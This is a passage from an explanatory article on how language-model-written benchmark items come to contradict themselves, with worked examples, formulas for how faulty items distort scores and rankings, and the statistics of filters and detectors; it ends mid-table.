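# Contradictions in test items written by language models: how they arise and how to catch them

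## How models write test items, and what makes an item contradict itself

A language model is a computer program that learns from large quantities of text and then produces text. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items, to measure what these models can do. Each item consists of a question, any context that goes with it (a passage, a story, a dialogue or a set of documents), and an answer key, which is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

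People wrote the items in most early benchmarks or took them from school and professional exams. Many benchmark builders now have language models write new items or rewrite old ones, and some of these items contain statements that cannot all be true. Such an item can still read well, and it may have two defensible answers even though only one is scored as correct.

### Why builders use models

Questions written by experts are expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, put the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions by specialists, at over $120,000, or about $270 a question. Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-written test, had $500,000 set aside for its questions. By comparison, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, paid $514.76 in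 model fees for 1,854 finished questions on machine learning and finance, or about 28 cents each.

That figure leaves out people's time. Two experts spent 118 hours inspecting samples of the questions, at roughly 24 minutes a question. At that pace, the whole set would have taken them about 740 hours. Models have made items cheap to write, but reading them carefully takes about as long as it always did, so most of the saving depends on nobody reading every item closely.

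Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A model trained on a question may recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates its ability. Searching the training data for matching strings of words does not solve this. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes problems from the mathematics test MATH-500 that turned up in training data in Chinese translation, some of them altered to ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Test builders who can produce new items on demand may be able to stay ahead of such leaks. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates scenarios to test for whatever behaviour a researcher specifies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cited both contamination and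 the slowness of writing tests by hand when it released the tool.

Much of this work is rewriting, in which a model paraphrases or summarizes a text, changes its setting, adds detail or alters facts. Sun and colleagues compared 20 ways of updating a benchmark, from swapping in synonyms to having a model write a new question on the same concept. They trained ten models on the original items and scored each method on two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions that a model that has never seen the benchmark gets right in both the old and new versions or wrong in both. Resistance is the share of questions for which training a model on the old version doesn't change its result on the new one.

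On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, synonym replacement kept fidelity at 0.935 but raised resistance only from 0.882 to 0.888 (under the milder of two training regimes). A method in which a model writes a new question about how concepts relate reached a resistance of 0.970, but fidelity fell to 0.666. No method scored well on both measures. Builders worried about contamination therefore have an incentive to rewrite items more heavily, which gives the model more facts to keep consistent.

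### From seed to finished item

The builder starts with a seed item or a source text, such as a textbook chapter, and a model rewrites it. The model then writes a question about the new text or adapts the old question, and supplies the answer key by either copying it from the seed or working it out again. The last step is a filter, which consists of a detector and a rule for discarding or repairing the items the detector flags. The detector may be a program, another model or a person.

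In one widely used seed question, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 ways for a model to rewrite this question, including changing the numbers, adding an unexpected event, and reversing the calculation so that the yearly total is given and the length of a letter is the answer. Each change affects other parts of the item. If the letters grow from three pages to five, the answer key must change from 624 to 1,040. If the question also mentions the yearly total, that number must change too, or the item contradicts itself.

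Benchmark builders divide the work between models and people in different ways. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that act in simulated scenes, describes one benchmark built from the tasks in more than thirty earlier benchmarks. Its builders used those tasks as seeds, had several models expand the tasks, and had experts choose which results to keep.

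Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialKnowEval*, built a benchmark from papers, standards and textbooks. A script cut these documents into sections, and a model extracted the fragments richest in knowledge. The model Qwen-Plus then wrote four questions from each of 12,151 source texts, one each for memory, comprehension, reasoning and engineering application, with an answer and an explanation. Automatic checks removed 3,100 of the resulting 48,604 questions. Human reviewers removed 2,222 more, including 745 that nobody could answer without the source document. The remaining 43,282 form the benchmark.

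The automatic checks covered format, the balance of the answer options, very short answers, and whether the source supported the answer, but they didn't compare the statements within a question with one another. Reviewers checked the open-ended questions for logical consistency between question, reasoning and answer. They used a single label for logical gaps, ambiguity and missing steps, so nobody can tell from the counts how many of the rejected questions contradicted themselves, a problem that is common in this literature.

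Late in Islam and colleagues' pipeline, the same model that wrote each question rereads it for internal contradictions, grammar and completeness, and repairs any problems it finds. A second model, from another developer, checks the solution and makes the final decision to accept or reject the question.

### What a contradiction is

For example, a passage might make three statements: Ana joined the company in March 2021, she was promoted after exactly two years, and she was promoted in March 2023. The question is "How long had Ana worked there when she was promoted?", and the key is two years. A model then rewrites the passage to make it new, but changes only the joining date, to March 2022.

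Each sentence is still possible by itself, and so is each pair, but all three can't be true together. If Ana joined in March 2022 and waited two years, her promotion came in March 2024. If she joined in March 2022 and was promoted in March 2023, she waited one year. If she was promoted in March 2023 after two years, she joined in March 2021. The passage now supports two answers to the question: two years, which a reader can copy from the second sentence, and one year, which comes from subtracting the dates.

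The example depends on an equation, promotion date = joining date + interval, in which any two terms fix the third. A synthetic geometry question from Liang and colleagues has the same structure. It asks for the area of a rectangle that is 10 m long and 5 m wide and has a perimeter of 50 m, but those sides give a perimeter of 30 m. The area is 50 square metres if calculated from the two sides, 150 from the length and perimeter (which imply a width of 15 m), and 100 from the width and perimeter. Texts with many totals, ages, durations and rankings contain many such equations, and a rewrite that changes a single term can break one.

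A contradiction doesn't have to involve numbers. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) uses three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Again, the contradiction appears only when the third claim is added.

A contradiction, then, is a set of statements that cannot all be true together, given ordinary background knowledge. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal version for stories, under the name of continuity error. Let f be a story and F = {φ₁, …, φₙ} the set of statements that are true in it. A statement φₑ in F is a continuity error if

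isTrue(f, F ∖ {φₑ}) ⇒ isTrue(f, ¬φₑ)

In other words, φₑ is an error if the rest of the story implies that it is false. In Ana's case, the promotion date and the interval put her arrival in March 2021, so the joining date of March 2022 is an error. But the joining date and the interval put her promotion in March 2024, so the promotion date is an error too. By the same reasoning, so is the interval. The definition therefore establishes that the statements conflict, but not which one is the mistake. Only someone who has the seed can know that the rewriting introduced the error in the joining date.

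In classical logic, contradictory statements imply every other statement, so every claim about an impossible story is "vacuously" true. Sclar and colleagues consider this too harsh for accidental slips, since readers can still make sense of a story in which a character's wound has moved to another limb. The same leniency can apply to test items. If the passage also mentions Ana's dog, the conflicting dates don't affect a question about the dog. It helps to find the smallest set of conflicting statements, meaning one that becomes consistent if any statement is removed, and to check whether that set affects the answer.

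Many contradictions also depend on something that nobody wrote down. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, and reporters then spend the film looking for the meaning of his last words. The conflict appears only once the viewer adds that nobody can hear the words of a man who dies alone. Sclar and colleagues therefore have a second definition:

isTrue(f, F ∖ {φₑ}) ∧ isTrue(f, TF(F ∖ {φₑ})) ⇒ isTrue(f, ¬φₑ)

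The operator TF selects the reader's beliefs that carry over into the story. Under a test from the philosopher David Lewis, a belief carries over if some world where the story and the belief are both true is closer to the world as the reader takes it to be than any world where the story is true and the belief is false. Beliefs about London's street plan carry over into the Sherlock Holmes stories, but the belief that animals cannot talk does not carry over into a fairy tale with a talking horse. Ana's case requires only the calendar, but other cases depend on what a reader takes for granted, and careful readers can disagree.

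### Faults that are not contradictions

One way to distinguish the faults in test items is to ask how many situations fit an item's text. If the item contradicts itself, no situation fits.

A falsehood describes a situation that is possible but not real. This isn't necessarily a defect. RepliQA, one of the benchmarks that Sun and colleagues used, consists of questions about invented passages on fictional entities, and a model can answer them correctly from the passage. An ambiguous text has several possible readings. In "Ana met Eva after her promotion", either woman may have had the promotion. When information is missing, too many situations fit the text. Liang and colleagues give the example of a question about the area of a rectangle whose length and width are in the ratio 2:1. Rectangles of every size fit this description.

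An item whose only fault is a wrong answer key is a different case. Its text is sound and determines the answer, but the builder recorded another one. An expert inspected a random tenth of the machine-learning questions from Islam and colleagues and found three errors, all involving a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor in the use of a theorem.

Rewriting can also produce wrong keys. Sun and colleagues show an example in which a model rewrote the question "At what age can you vote?" The model added a preamble about civic participation and the words "In the United States", which made the original answer incorrect. The key would contradict the question only if the American voting age counted as background knowledge. Under the more useful convention, whatever an item tests is not background for that item, so this is a wrong key. A contradiction is a conflict that a reader can establish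 from the item itself, with the help of arithmetic, the calendar and the meanings of words.

Published categories do not match these exactly. Liang and colleagues sort faulty mathematics questions into expression errors, missing conditions, contradictions and a fourth class, "unrealistic", for results such as a fractional number of people. By the definition above, a question that implies there is half a person in a room is contradictory, because the number of people must be whole. Their own example of the class is weak, because ten train carriages can average 32.5 passengers each if they hold 325 in total. Their annotators, all science and engineering graduates, agreed less about contradictions than about the other three types, on both easier and harder questions. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.80 for contradictions in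 the easier questions and 0.69 in the harder ones. A figure for "contradictions" in one study may therefore include items that another study would classify differently.

### Where the conflict lies and what it concerns

The three statements about Ana conflict within the context. Small changes to the item move the conflict. If the passage says that Ana left in 2022 without any promotion, but the question still asks how long she had worked there when she was promoted, the conflict is between context and question, because the question presupposes an event that the context rules out. If the rewritten passage instead omits the middle sentence, Ana joins in March 2022 and is promoted in March 2023. The passage is then consistent and the answer is one year, but a key of two years, carried over from the seed, conflicts with the context.

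Conflicts can also run across documents. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) covers artificial company records, in which the same incident should appear in a chat thread, a support ticket, a report on what went wrong, and an invoice. When a model invents details as it writes, times and facts can differ between documents, even though each document may be flawless on its own. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), on systems that fetch documents before they answer, distinguishes conflicts inside one document, conflicts between two, and "conditional" contradictions, in which a third document makes two compatible ones clash. Ana's statements would form a conditional contradiction if each were in a separate memo. Finally, two items from the same text may have keys that cannot both be right, as when one dates Ana's promotion to March 2023 and the other to March 2024.

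The other way to sort contradictions is by the kind of fact in dispute. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides consistency errors in model-written stories into five categories and 19 subtypes. Some of these, such as abandoned plot elements and shifts of tone, are storytelling faults in which every statement could still be true, so a shorter list is enough for test items. In the table, the patient and telephone examples come from Li and colleagues, the rectangle from Liang and colleagues, and the dragon from Sclar and colleagues.

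| Kind of fact | Example | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A meeting ends at 3 p.m. A woman who arrives at 4 p.m. speaks at it. | She came after the end. |
| Quantity | A rectangle measures 10 m by 5 m and has a perimeter of 50 m. | The sides give 30 m. |
| Identity | A patient's file bears the name Michael Johnson, and his identity card the name Robert Wilson. | One man has two names. |
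| Rule of the setting | A lady in nineteenth-century London takes out her iPhone and sends a message. | The period had no such device. |
| Cause | A dragon lies in a year-long sleep. Then he chases the prince. | Nothing has woken him. |

With some imagination, a reader can explain away all of these except the rectangle. The patient may have changed his name, and the dragon may have woken by himself. Outside arithmetic and the calendar, "cannot all be true" usually means "cannot all be true unless something odd happened that the writer left out", so there is no sharp line between a contradiction and missing information.

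### Accidental and planted contradictions

The contradiction in the Ana passage is accidental. A rewrite changed one fact but not the facts that depended on it. Sclar and colleagues found contradictions that arose in other ways. The sleeping dragon comes from a fairy tale in which his brothers wake him, but a model's summary left out the waking. In modern retellings, a horse still talked to its owner as in the original tale, and none of the characters found this strange. Finding out how often such errors occur requires experiments.

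A planted contradiction is one that somebody puts into a text on purpose, to test whether readers or programs notice it. The rectangle is an example, because it comes from a prompt in which Liang and colleagues told models to write questions with conflicting conditions. Sclar and colleagues plant contradictions in stories written by people. A model divides a story into three acts, lists the facts that the first act establishes, and rewrites the whole story with one of these facts reversed. It may have to change other details too, since a character with a new nationality may need a new name. The researchers then join the original first act to the rewritten second and third. This deliberately produces the kind of contradiction that arose by accident with Ana, with the old fact in one part of the text and the consequences of the new one in another. Human readers accepted only 207 of roughly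 300 edited stories as containing a real error.

Experimenters who plant contradictions know which texts contain them and where. They can therefore calculate a detector's recall, the share of contradictory items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound items it flags. With accidental contradictions, someone must first find them by reading the items carefully, and the count depends on how good the reader is. But planted contradictions are selected in ways that accidental ones are not. Sclar and colleagues kept only facts of middling importance to the plot and threw out stories in which the rewriting had made more than five changes. A detector's recall on planted contradictions may therefore be higher or lower than its recall on accidental ones.

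## What contradictory items do to scores, and what a filter can achieve, by calculation

A contradictory item has no single right answer, but the grader still compares every response with the key. The effect on a model's score depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of items with a contradiction that affects the answer, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and g the chance that on a contradictory item the model chooses the reading that the key assumes. The expected score is

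S = (1 − e)a + eg

In the passage about Ana, the key is two years. A model that copies the interval from the second sentence scores the point and one that subtracts the dates doesn't, though neither reasoned badly. So g reflects how a model tends to read more than its ability.

The formula assumes that all the other items have correct keys, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the sound items are typical of what the benchmark was meant to test. It also gives only an average, and on a benchmark of 1,000 items, a score of 0.88 has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of items alone.

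### Ceilings, gaps and ranks

Suppose a fraction e of the items are contradictory, and a model's answers match the key on a fraction g of those. If the model answers every sound item correctly, it scores 1 − e(1 − g). With e = 0.06 and g = 0.5, that is 0.97. The model can score above 1 − e only by matching some of the faulty keys.

The same arithmetic applies to wrong keys, with g as the chance of reproducing the error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents used to test classifiers, estimates that 10.5% of the labels are wrong. At that error rate, a classifier that scores 98.8% must reproduce at least 89% of the wrong labels, even if it gets everything else right. Faulty items matter less when scores are far below the ceiling. In *TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether a model can tell if a telephone speaker has finished talking, about 97.1% of the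 labels are right but the best model scores only 86.13%, so correcting the labels wouldn't raise its score much.

For two models A and B, the difference in scores is

S_A − S_B = (1 − e)(a_A − a_B) + e(g_A − g_B)

If the models have the same g, the second term is zero and the gap is multiplied by 1 − e, so the order of the models stays the same. A true lead of 10 points becomes 9.4 points when e is 0.06, and 7 points when e is 0.3.

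The order can change if g differs. Suppose again that e = 0.06. Model A has a = 0.90 and g = 0.5, and model B has a = 0.88 and g = 0.9. Then

S_A = 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.876

S_B = 0.94 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.881

Model B scores higher than model A although it is worse on every kind of item that has a right answer. With these values of e and a, B overtakes A once its g exceeds A's by about 0.31. B's lead here is half a point, so on 1,000 items chance could easily hide it or produce a similar one.

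Faulty items have changed model rankings. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after a revision dealt with the roughly 5% of questions that were invalid. On a test of turning questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after correction. Both cases involve a mixture of faults, not only contradictions.

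But a few percent of bad items need not change how models rank. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for code-writing models, describes a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues of the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Correcting the labels left the rankings on the full test sets unchanged. Ranks flipped only when the researchers raised the share of images that had been mislabelled. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose by 6 percentage points. The larger networks had learned the systematic labelling errors in their training data better, so the models with the higher a also had the higher g. When that happens, bad items exaggerate the better model's lead.

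Usually nobody knows g. If a model scores 0.88 and e is 0.06, its accuracy on sound items could be anywhere from 0.872 (if g is 1) to 0.936 (if g is 0). Two models whose scores differ by less than e therefore can't be ranked with certainty on the sound items, even with unlimited data. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect reference test. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) narrows such ranges by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that where the reference test is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to agree with it as to disagree. The equivalent assumption here is that g is at least 0.5, which lowers the top of the range from 0.936 to 0.904.

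A high g can also come from memory, if a model has seen the published keys. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of choosing the right dictionary sense of a word, describes a test for this. If a model is repeating the old keys from memory, correcting them should lower its accuracy on the items whose keys changed. The study concluded that competence explained the leading models' scores better than memory did.

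### Why reporting the contradiction costs points

A careful reader of the Ana passage would reply that the dates and the interval conflict, but the grader marks this reply wrong because the key is "two years". A model that always reports contradictions therefore has g = 0. At e = 0.06, such a model with a = 0.90 scores 0.846, while a model with a = 0.88 that guesses and matches half of the faulty keys scores 0.857.

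*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this point more generally. A binary grader awards either 0 or 1, and always 0 for abstaining. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

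The paper proposes telling models that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold, and that "I don't know" scores 0. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. If a model assigns probability 2/3 to "two years" being the key to the Ana question, its expected score from answering is 2/3 − 9/3, or about −2.3 points, so it would do better to abstain. This removes the reward for guessing, but a model still gets no points for finding the contradiction.

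In classical logic, a proof that the keyed answer follows from a contradictory passage is no evidence that the item is sound, because every rival answer follows too. The passage gives Ana's wait as two years, but its dates imply that she did not wait two years. It follows from the stated interval that she waited two years or seven years. Since she did not wait two years, she waited seven. The same steps prove any other number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), this form of argument goes back to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

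In *FLOWEDIT*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) take a different view, that a conflicting problem is usually "multiply solvable". They look for the maximal consistent subsets of the problem's conditions, meaning consistent subsets that become inconsistent if any other condition from the problem is added. Each subset that determines a unique solution counts as one reading, and the correct response is the set of answers from all the readings. They train a model to list these answers instead of silently committing to one.

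The rectangle whose perimeter doesn't fit its sides has three such subsets, each a pair of conditions that gives one of the three areas calculated earlier. The Ana passage also has three, two that give two years and one that gives one year. A model that picked a subset at random would have g = 1/3 on the rectangle, whichever area is the key, and g = 2/3 on the Ana question. Real models don't pick at random, but this shows that g depends on the item as well as the model.

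The idea goes back in logic to at least 1970, when Rescher and Manor proposed that a conclusion follows from inconsistent premises if it follows classically from at least one maximal consistent subset of them. By that definition, "one year" and "two years" both follow from the Ana passage, but "seven years" doesn't. If an answer follows from every such subset, as the name of Ana's dog would, the contradiction doesn't affect that question.

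This approach is much more useful for grading than classical logic, but it treats all the conditions as equally credible. In an accidental contradiction, one statement is usually a mistake, so some of the listed answers were not intended. A builder would also have to find the contradiction before replacing the single key with a set of answers, and could repair the item at that point instead.

### What a filter leaves behind

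Suppose a builder has 1,000 items, of which 100 are contradictory, and a detector with a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Discarding everything it flags gives these numbers:

| | Contradictory | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and discarded | 75 | 180 | 255 |
| Kept | 25 | 720 | 745 |

The filter reduces the share of contradictory items from 10% to 3.4%, but it also discards a fifth of the sound ones. In general, a filter with recall r and false-alarm rate f multiplies the odds that an item is contradictory by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which here is 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31. Adding a second detector of the same quality would reduce the share to 1.1% if its errors were independent of the first one's, but together the two would discard 324 of the 900 sound items. If both detectors miss the same contradictions and raise the same false alarms,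 the second changes nothing.

When contradictions are rarer, the detector discards more sound items for each contradictory one it catches. If only 20 of the 1,000 items are contradictory, the same detector discards 196 sound items and catches 15 contradictory ones. That is about 13 sound items discarded for each contradictory one caught, compared with 2.4 before.

*PADMÉ* (2026) filtered model-written data for testing the judges of AI agents, and people then checked the labels. Filtering raised the share of valid labels from 73.3% to 84.6%, which halved the odds of an invalid label. It also discarded some valid data, since people judged 14 of 36 pairs rejected by one of the filters to be valid.

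Sending the flagged items to people for repair avoids most of this loss. Islam and colleagues' experts needed 24 minutes a question. At that rate, checking the 255 flagged items takes 102 hours, and checking all 1,000 takes 400. But a repair that makes an item consistent doesn't necessarily make it correct. Changing any one of the three statements about Ana removes the contradiction, and one of those changes makes the answer one year. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a similar problem with probability forecasts. They asked a language model to reconcile related forecasts without training it for the task. It removed every inconsistency they measured, but the forecasts' error score (the Brier score) got about 4% worse.

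A detector's flags are also a poor guide to how many items are contradictory. In the example it flags 25.5% of the items when the true share is 10%, and it would flag 20% of a perfect benchmark. If p is the share of items flagged, then p = re + f(1 − e), and solving for e gives

e = (p − f)/(r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in terms of sensitivity (r) and specificity (1 − f). Here it correctly returns (0.255 − 0.20)/(0.75 − 0.20) = 0.10, but it is fragile. If the builder wrongly believes the false-alarm rate is 15%, the estimate is 17.5%. In one case in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that check customer-service agents, the judge flagged nothing while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When nothing is flagged (p = 0), the formula gives zero or less, however many defects there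 are.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons can also go wrong when a judge's error rates differ from one model's output to another's. Suppose two writers each produce a set of items, and 10% of each set is contradictory. The detector's false-alarm rate is 20% on the first set and 15% on the second, perhaps because the second writer's style is plainer. A builder who uses 20% for both will estimate that 10% of the first set is contradictory but only 1.8% of the second.

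### Why checking every pair of sentences fails

Some detectors are natural language inference (NLI) models, which label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction, or neither. Checking every pair of sentences in a passage of n sentences takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 780 for a passage of 40.

If the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of sound pairs, a sound passage with 780 pairs produces 7.8 false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.99⁷⁸⁰, or about 0.0004, so the detector flags almost every passage. To flag only 20% of sound passages, the model would have to be wrong on only about 1 in 3,500 sound pairs.

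The average of 7.8 holds even if errors are not independent, but the share of texts flagged can change a great deal. Errors tend to cluster, for instance around one oddly worded sentence. In the extreme case, where all the errors fall in a few texts and every pair in those texts triggers one, the detector would flag only 1% of texts. Real detectors will fall somewhere in between. Comparing fewer pairs also reduces the share flagged. If the detector compares only sentences that share a person or event, and each sentence shares one with only five others, 100 pairs remain. With independent errors, it still flags 63% of sound texts, which is too many.

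Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three or more sentences are taken together. Any two of the statements about Ana are compatible, so even an NLI model that made no errors would find no contradiction in the passage. Covering every group of three among forty sentences would take 9,880 checks.

### What a clean sample can prove

A builder may instead read a random sample and find nothing wrong. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, worked out what follows from such a result for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

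π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 items the limit is 5.8%, just below the rate in the rank-flip example. To lower it to 1%, the builder would have to read 299 items without finding a fault, which would take about 120 hours at 24 minutes each.

These limits assume a random sample and a reader who never misses a contradiction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harm. A reader who catches three-quarters of contradictions and finds none in 50 items can conclude only that the rate is probably below 7.8%.

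### How filters select items and models

A filter that relies on models' answers is more likely to discard hard sound items than easy ones, a difference the calculation with 1,000 items left out. In blind re-solving, a second model answers each item without seeing the key, and the builder keeps the item only if the answers agree. Suppose the second model solves 95% of 600 easy sound items and 40% of 300 hard ones, and its answers match the key on half of the 100 contradictory items. The filter then keeps 570 easy items, 120 hard ones and 50 contradictory ones. It has discarded 210 sound items to remove 50 contradictory ones, and the hard share of the sound items has fallen from a third to about a sixth.

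Scores rise as a result. If a model gets 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones right, regardless of whether the filter model could solve them, filtering raises its accuracy on sound items from 83% to 89% without any change in its ability. A rise in scores after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filter removed bad items. *STaD* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 46.4% when filtering cut the set from 1,324 problems to 773, and suggests that the removed problems were disproportionately ambiguous or noisy. Accuracy would rise in the same way if they were merely harder. The paper also compares the mix of topics before and after filtering, but that doesn't measure difficulty.

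*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, notes that a weaker model used as the filter would probably have thrown out many difficult problems as unsolvable. The model's developers instead sampled 16 answers to each problem from a stronger model, and dropped problems where most of the answers agreed with one another but not with the key. This works only if the answer most samples agree on is usually right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that small models' most common answer to hard science problems is often wrong, and that agreement among a few samples doesn't show which problems to trust it on.

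*Proof2Hybrid* (2025) argues that a filter won't discard items for being hard if it looks for faults instead of solving the problem. Four models judged each mathematical definition or proof three times, and the filter kept it if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were favourable. A model that can't follow a proof finds no flaw in it, so the filter keeps the proof. That is probably right, but the filter also keeps a contradictory proof that the models can't follow, for the same reason.

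Selecting for difficulty has the opposite effect, because it concentrates faulty items. If a builder keeps only the items that one model fails, a sound item is kept with probability 1 − a and a contradictory one with probability 1 − g. With a = 0.90, g = 0.5 and e = 0.06, contradictory items rise from 6% of the set to 24%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect with wrong labels in ImageNet. About 11.1% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers failed. For this reason, people reviewed the questions in *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, that at least half of its four screening models missed.

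Filtering by agreement also favours models that resemble the filter. Suppose the filter model and two others, C and D, each answer 80% of the sound items correctly. C is a close relative of the filter model, and correctly answers 95% of the items the filter model solves but only 20% of the rest. D's successes are unrelated to the filter model's. After filtering, C scores 95% and D still scores 80%.

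The size of the effect depends on how similar the models are. *DRBENCHER* (2026) swapped the model in its difficulty filter for one from another developer, and 78.8% of the questions that had passed the first filter also passed the second. The other fifth had passed only because of the choice of filter model. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied models that both wrote and graded translation tests, and each model ranked itself first.

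Truong and colleagues spread this risk by using the answers of 40 to 91 models. They assume that a benchmark measures a single ability, so models that do well overall should also do better on each item. If the stronger models do worse on an item, it is flagged for a person to review. This catches a contradictory item if the stronger models are more likely to reject the key's reading, but not if all the models read the item the same way. The method therefore works better with models from many developers, and the study recommends at least ten.

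Human audits can have the same bias if a model's results determine which questions people review. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, but only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions stayed in if the model had matched the key at least once. After the review, the set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6.3 to 13.8 points. The score formula predicts some of this growth. But even if every removed question was faulty, a true lead of 13.8 points should have shown up as 7.9 before the review, assuming both models matched the faulty keys equally often. The difference between 7.9 and the observed 6.3 is in the direction one would expect from removing only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

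## Experiments that measure contradictions introduced by rewriting and generation

The size of e depends on how often models introduce contradictions when they write. One way to measure this is to have a model rewrite texts written by people and run the same detector on both versions. The rate at which the detector flags the originals is the baseline for the rewrites.

### Summaries and retellings

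Sclar and colleagues measured the contradictions that language models introduce when they summarize or rewrite short stories. They had each of several models summarize 200 fairy tales, in about 1,000 words apiece, and retell 207 classic stories in a modern setting while keeping their themes, central conflict and characters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect contradictions, then prompted it a second time to check whether each reported error was real.

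The detector flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. It flagged 14% of the originals used for the retellings, but 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best model, and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini, the worst. With about 200 stories in each group, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Claude 3.5 Haiku left the sleeping dragon's waking out of its summary, which shows that a summary can go wrong without adding anything. Strictly speaking, cutting a sentence can't make a consistent text contradictory, because any situation that fits the full text also fits what remains. The conflict arises because readers assume that a state lasts until something ends it, and the summary omits the event that ended the dragon's sleep. If the seed question had been "Who woke the dragon?" and a builder had used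 this summary as the context, the question would also have been unanswerable.

In the retellings, models tended to keep an event but remove the setting that made it believable, as with the talking horse.

All these percentages show how often the detector flagged a contradiction, not how often there was one. In Sclar and colleagues' own test, where half the stories were sound, the detector judged 74% of stories correctly. It flagged 14% of the sound stories, so it must have caught about 62% of the contradictory ones. If both rates held for the retellings, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the true share of contradictory retellings at about 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (by coincidence, the same as the share flagged) and 81% for GPT-4o-mini.

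But the false-alarm rate may well have been higher for the retellings. The models that Sclar and colleagues tested as detectors sometimes mistook magic for a logical error, and a modern retelling that keeps its magic probably leads to more mistakes of this kind. If the false-alarm rate on retellings were 27%, Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings might contain no contradictions. The comparison between summaries and originals is also uneven, because the detector is less accurate on longer stories and the originals were presumably longer. The study is therefore decent evidence that rewriting adds contradictions, but poor evidence of how many it adds.

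### Rewritten test questions

Because test questions come with answer keys, researchers can also look for damage by checking whether models still get the same questions right. Sun and colleagues did this on five benchmarks with their fidelity score, the share of questions on which a model's result stays the same after the benchmark is updated. Suppose a model gets only the first two of five questions right in the original version and only the last two right in the updated one. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but four of the five results have changed, so fidelity is 0.2.

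The table gives the average fidelity across ten models for four of the study's 20 methods. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A dash means the benchmark has no answer options to shuffle.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.922 | 0.864 | 0.964 |
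| Shuffled answer options | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.845 | – | – |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.761 | 0.779 | 0.742 | 0.962 |
| MPA | 0.719 | 0.686 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.957 |

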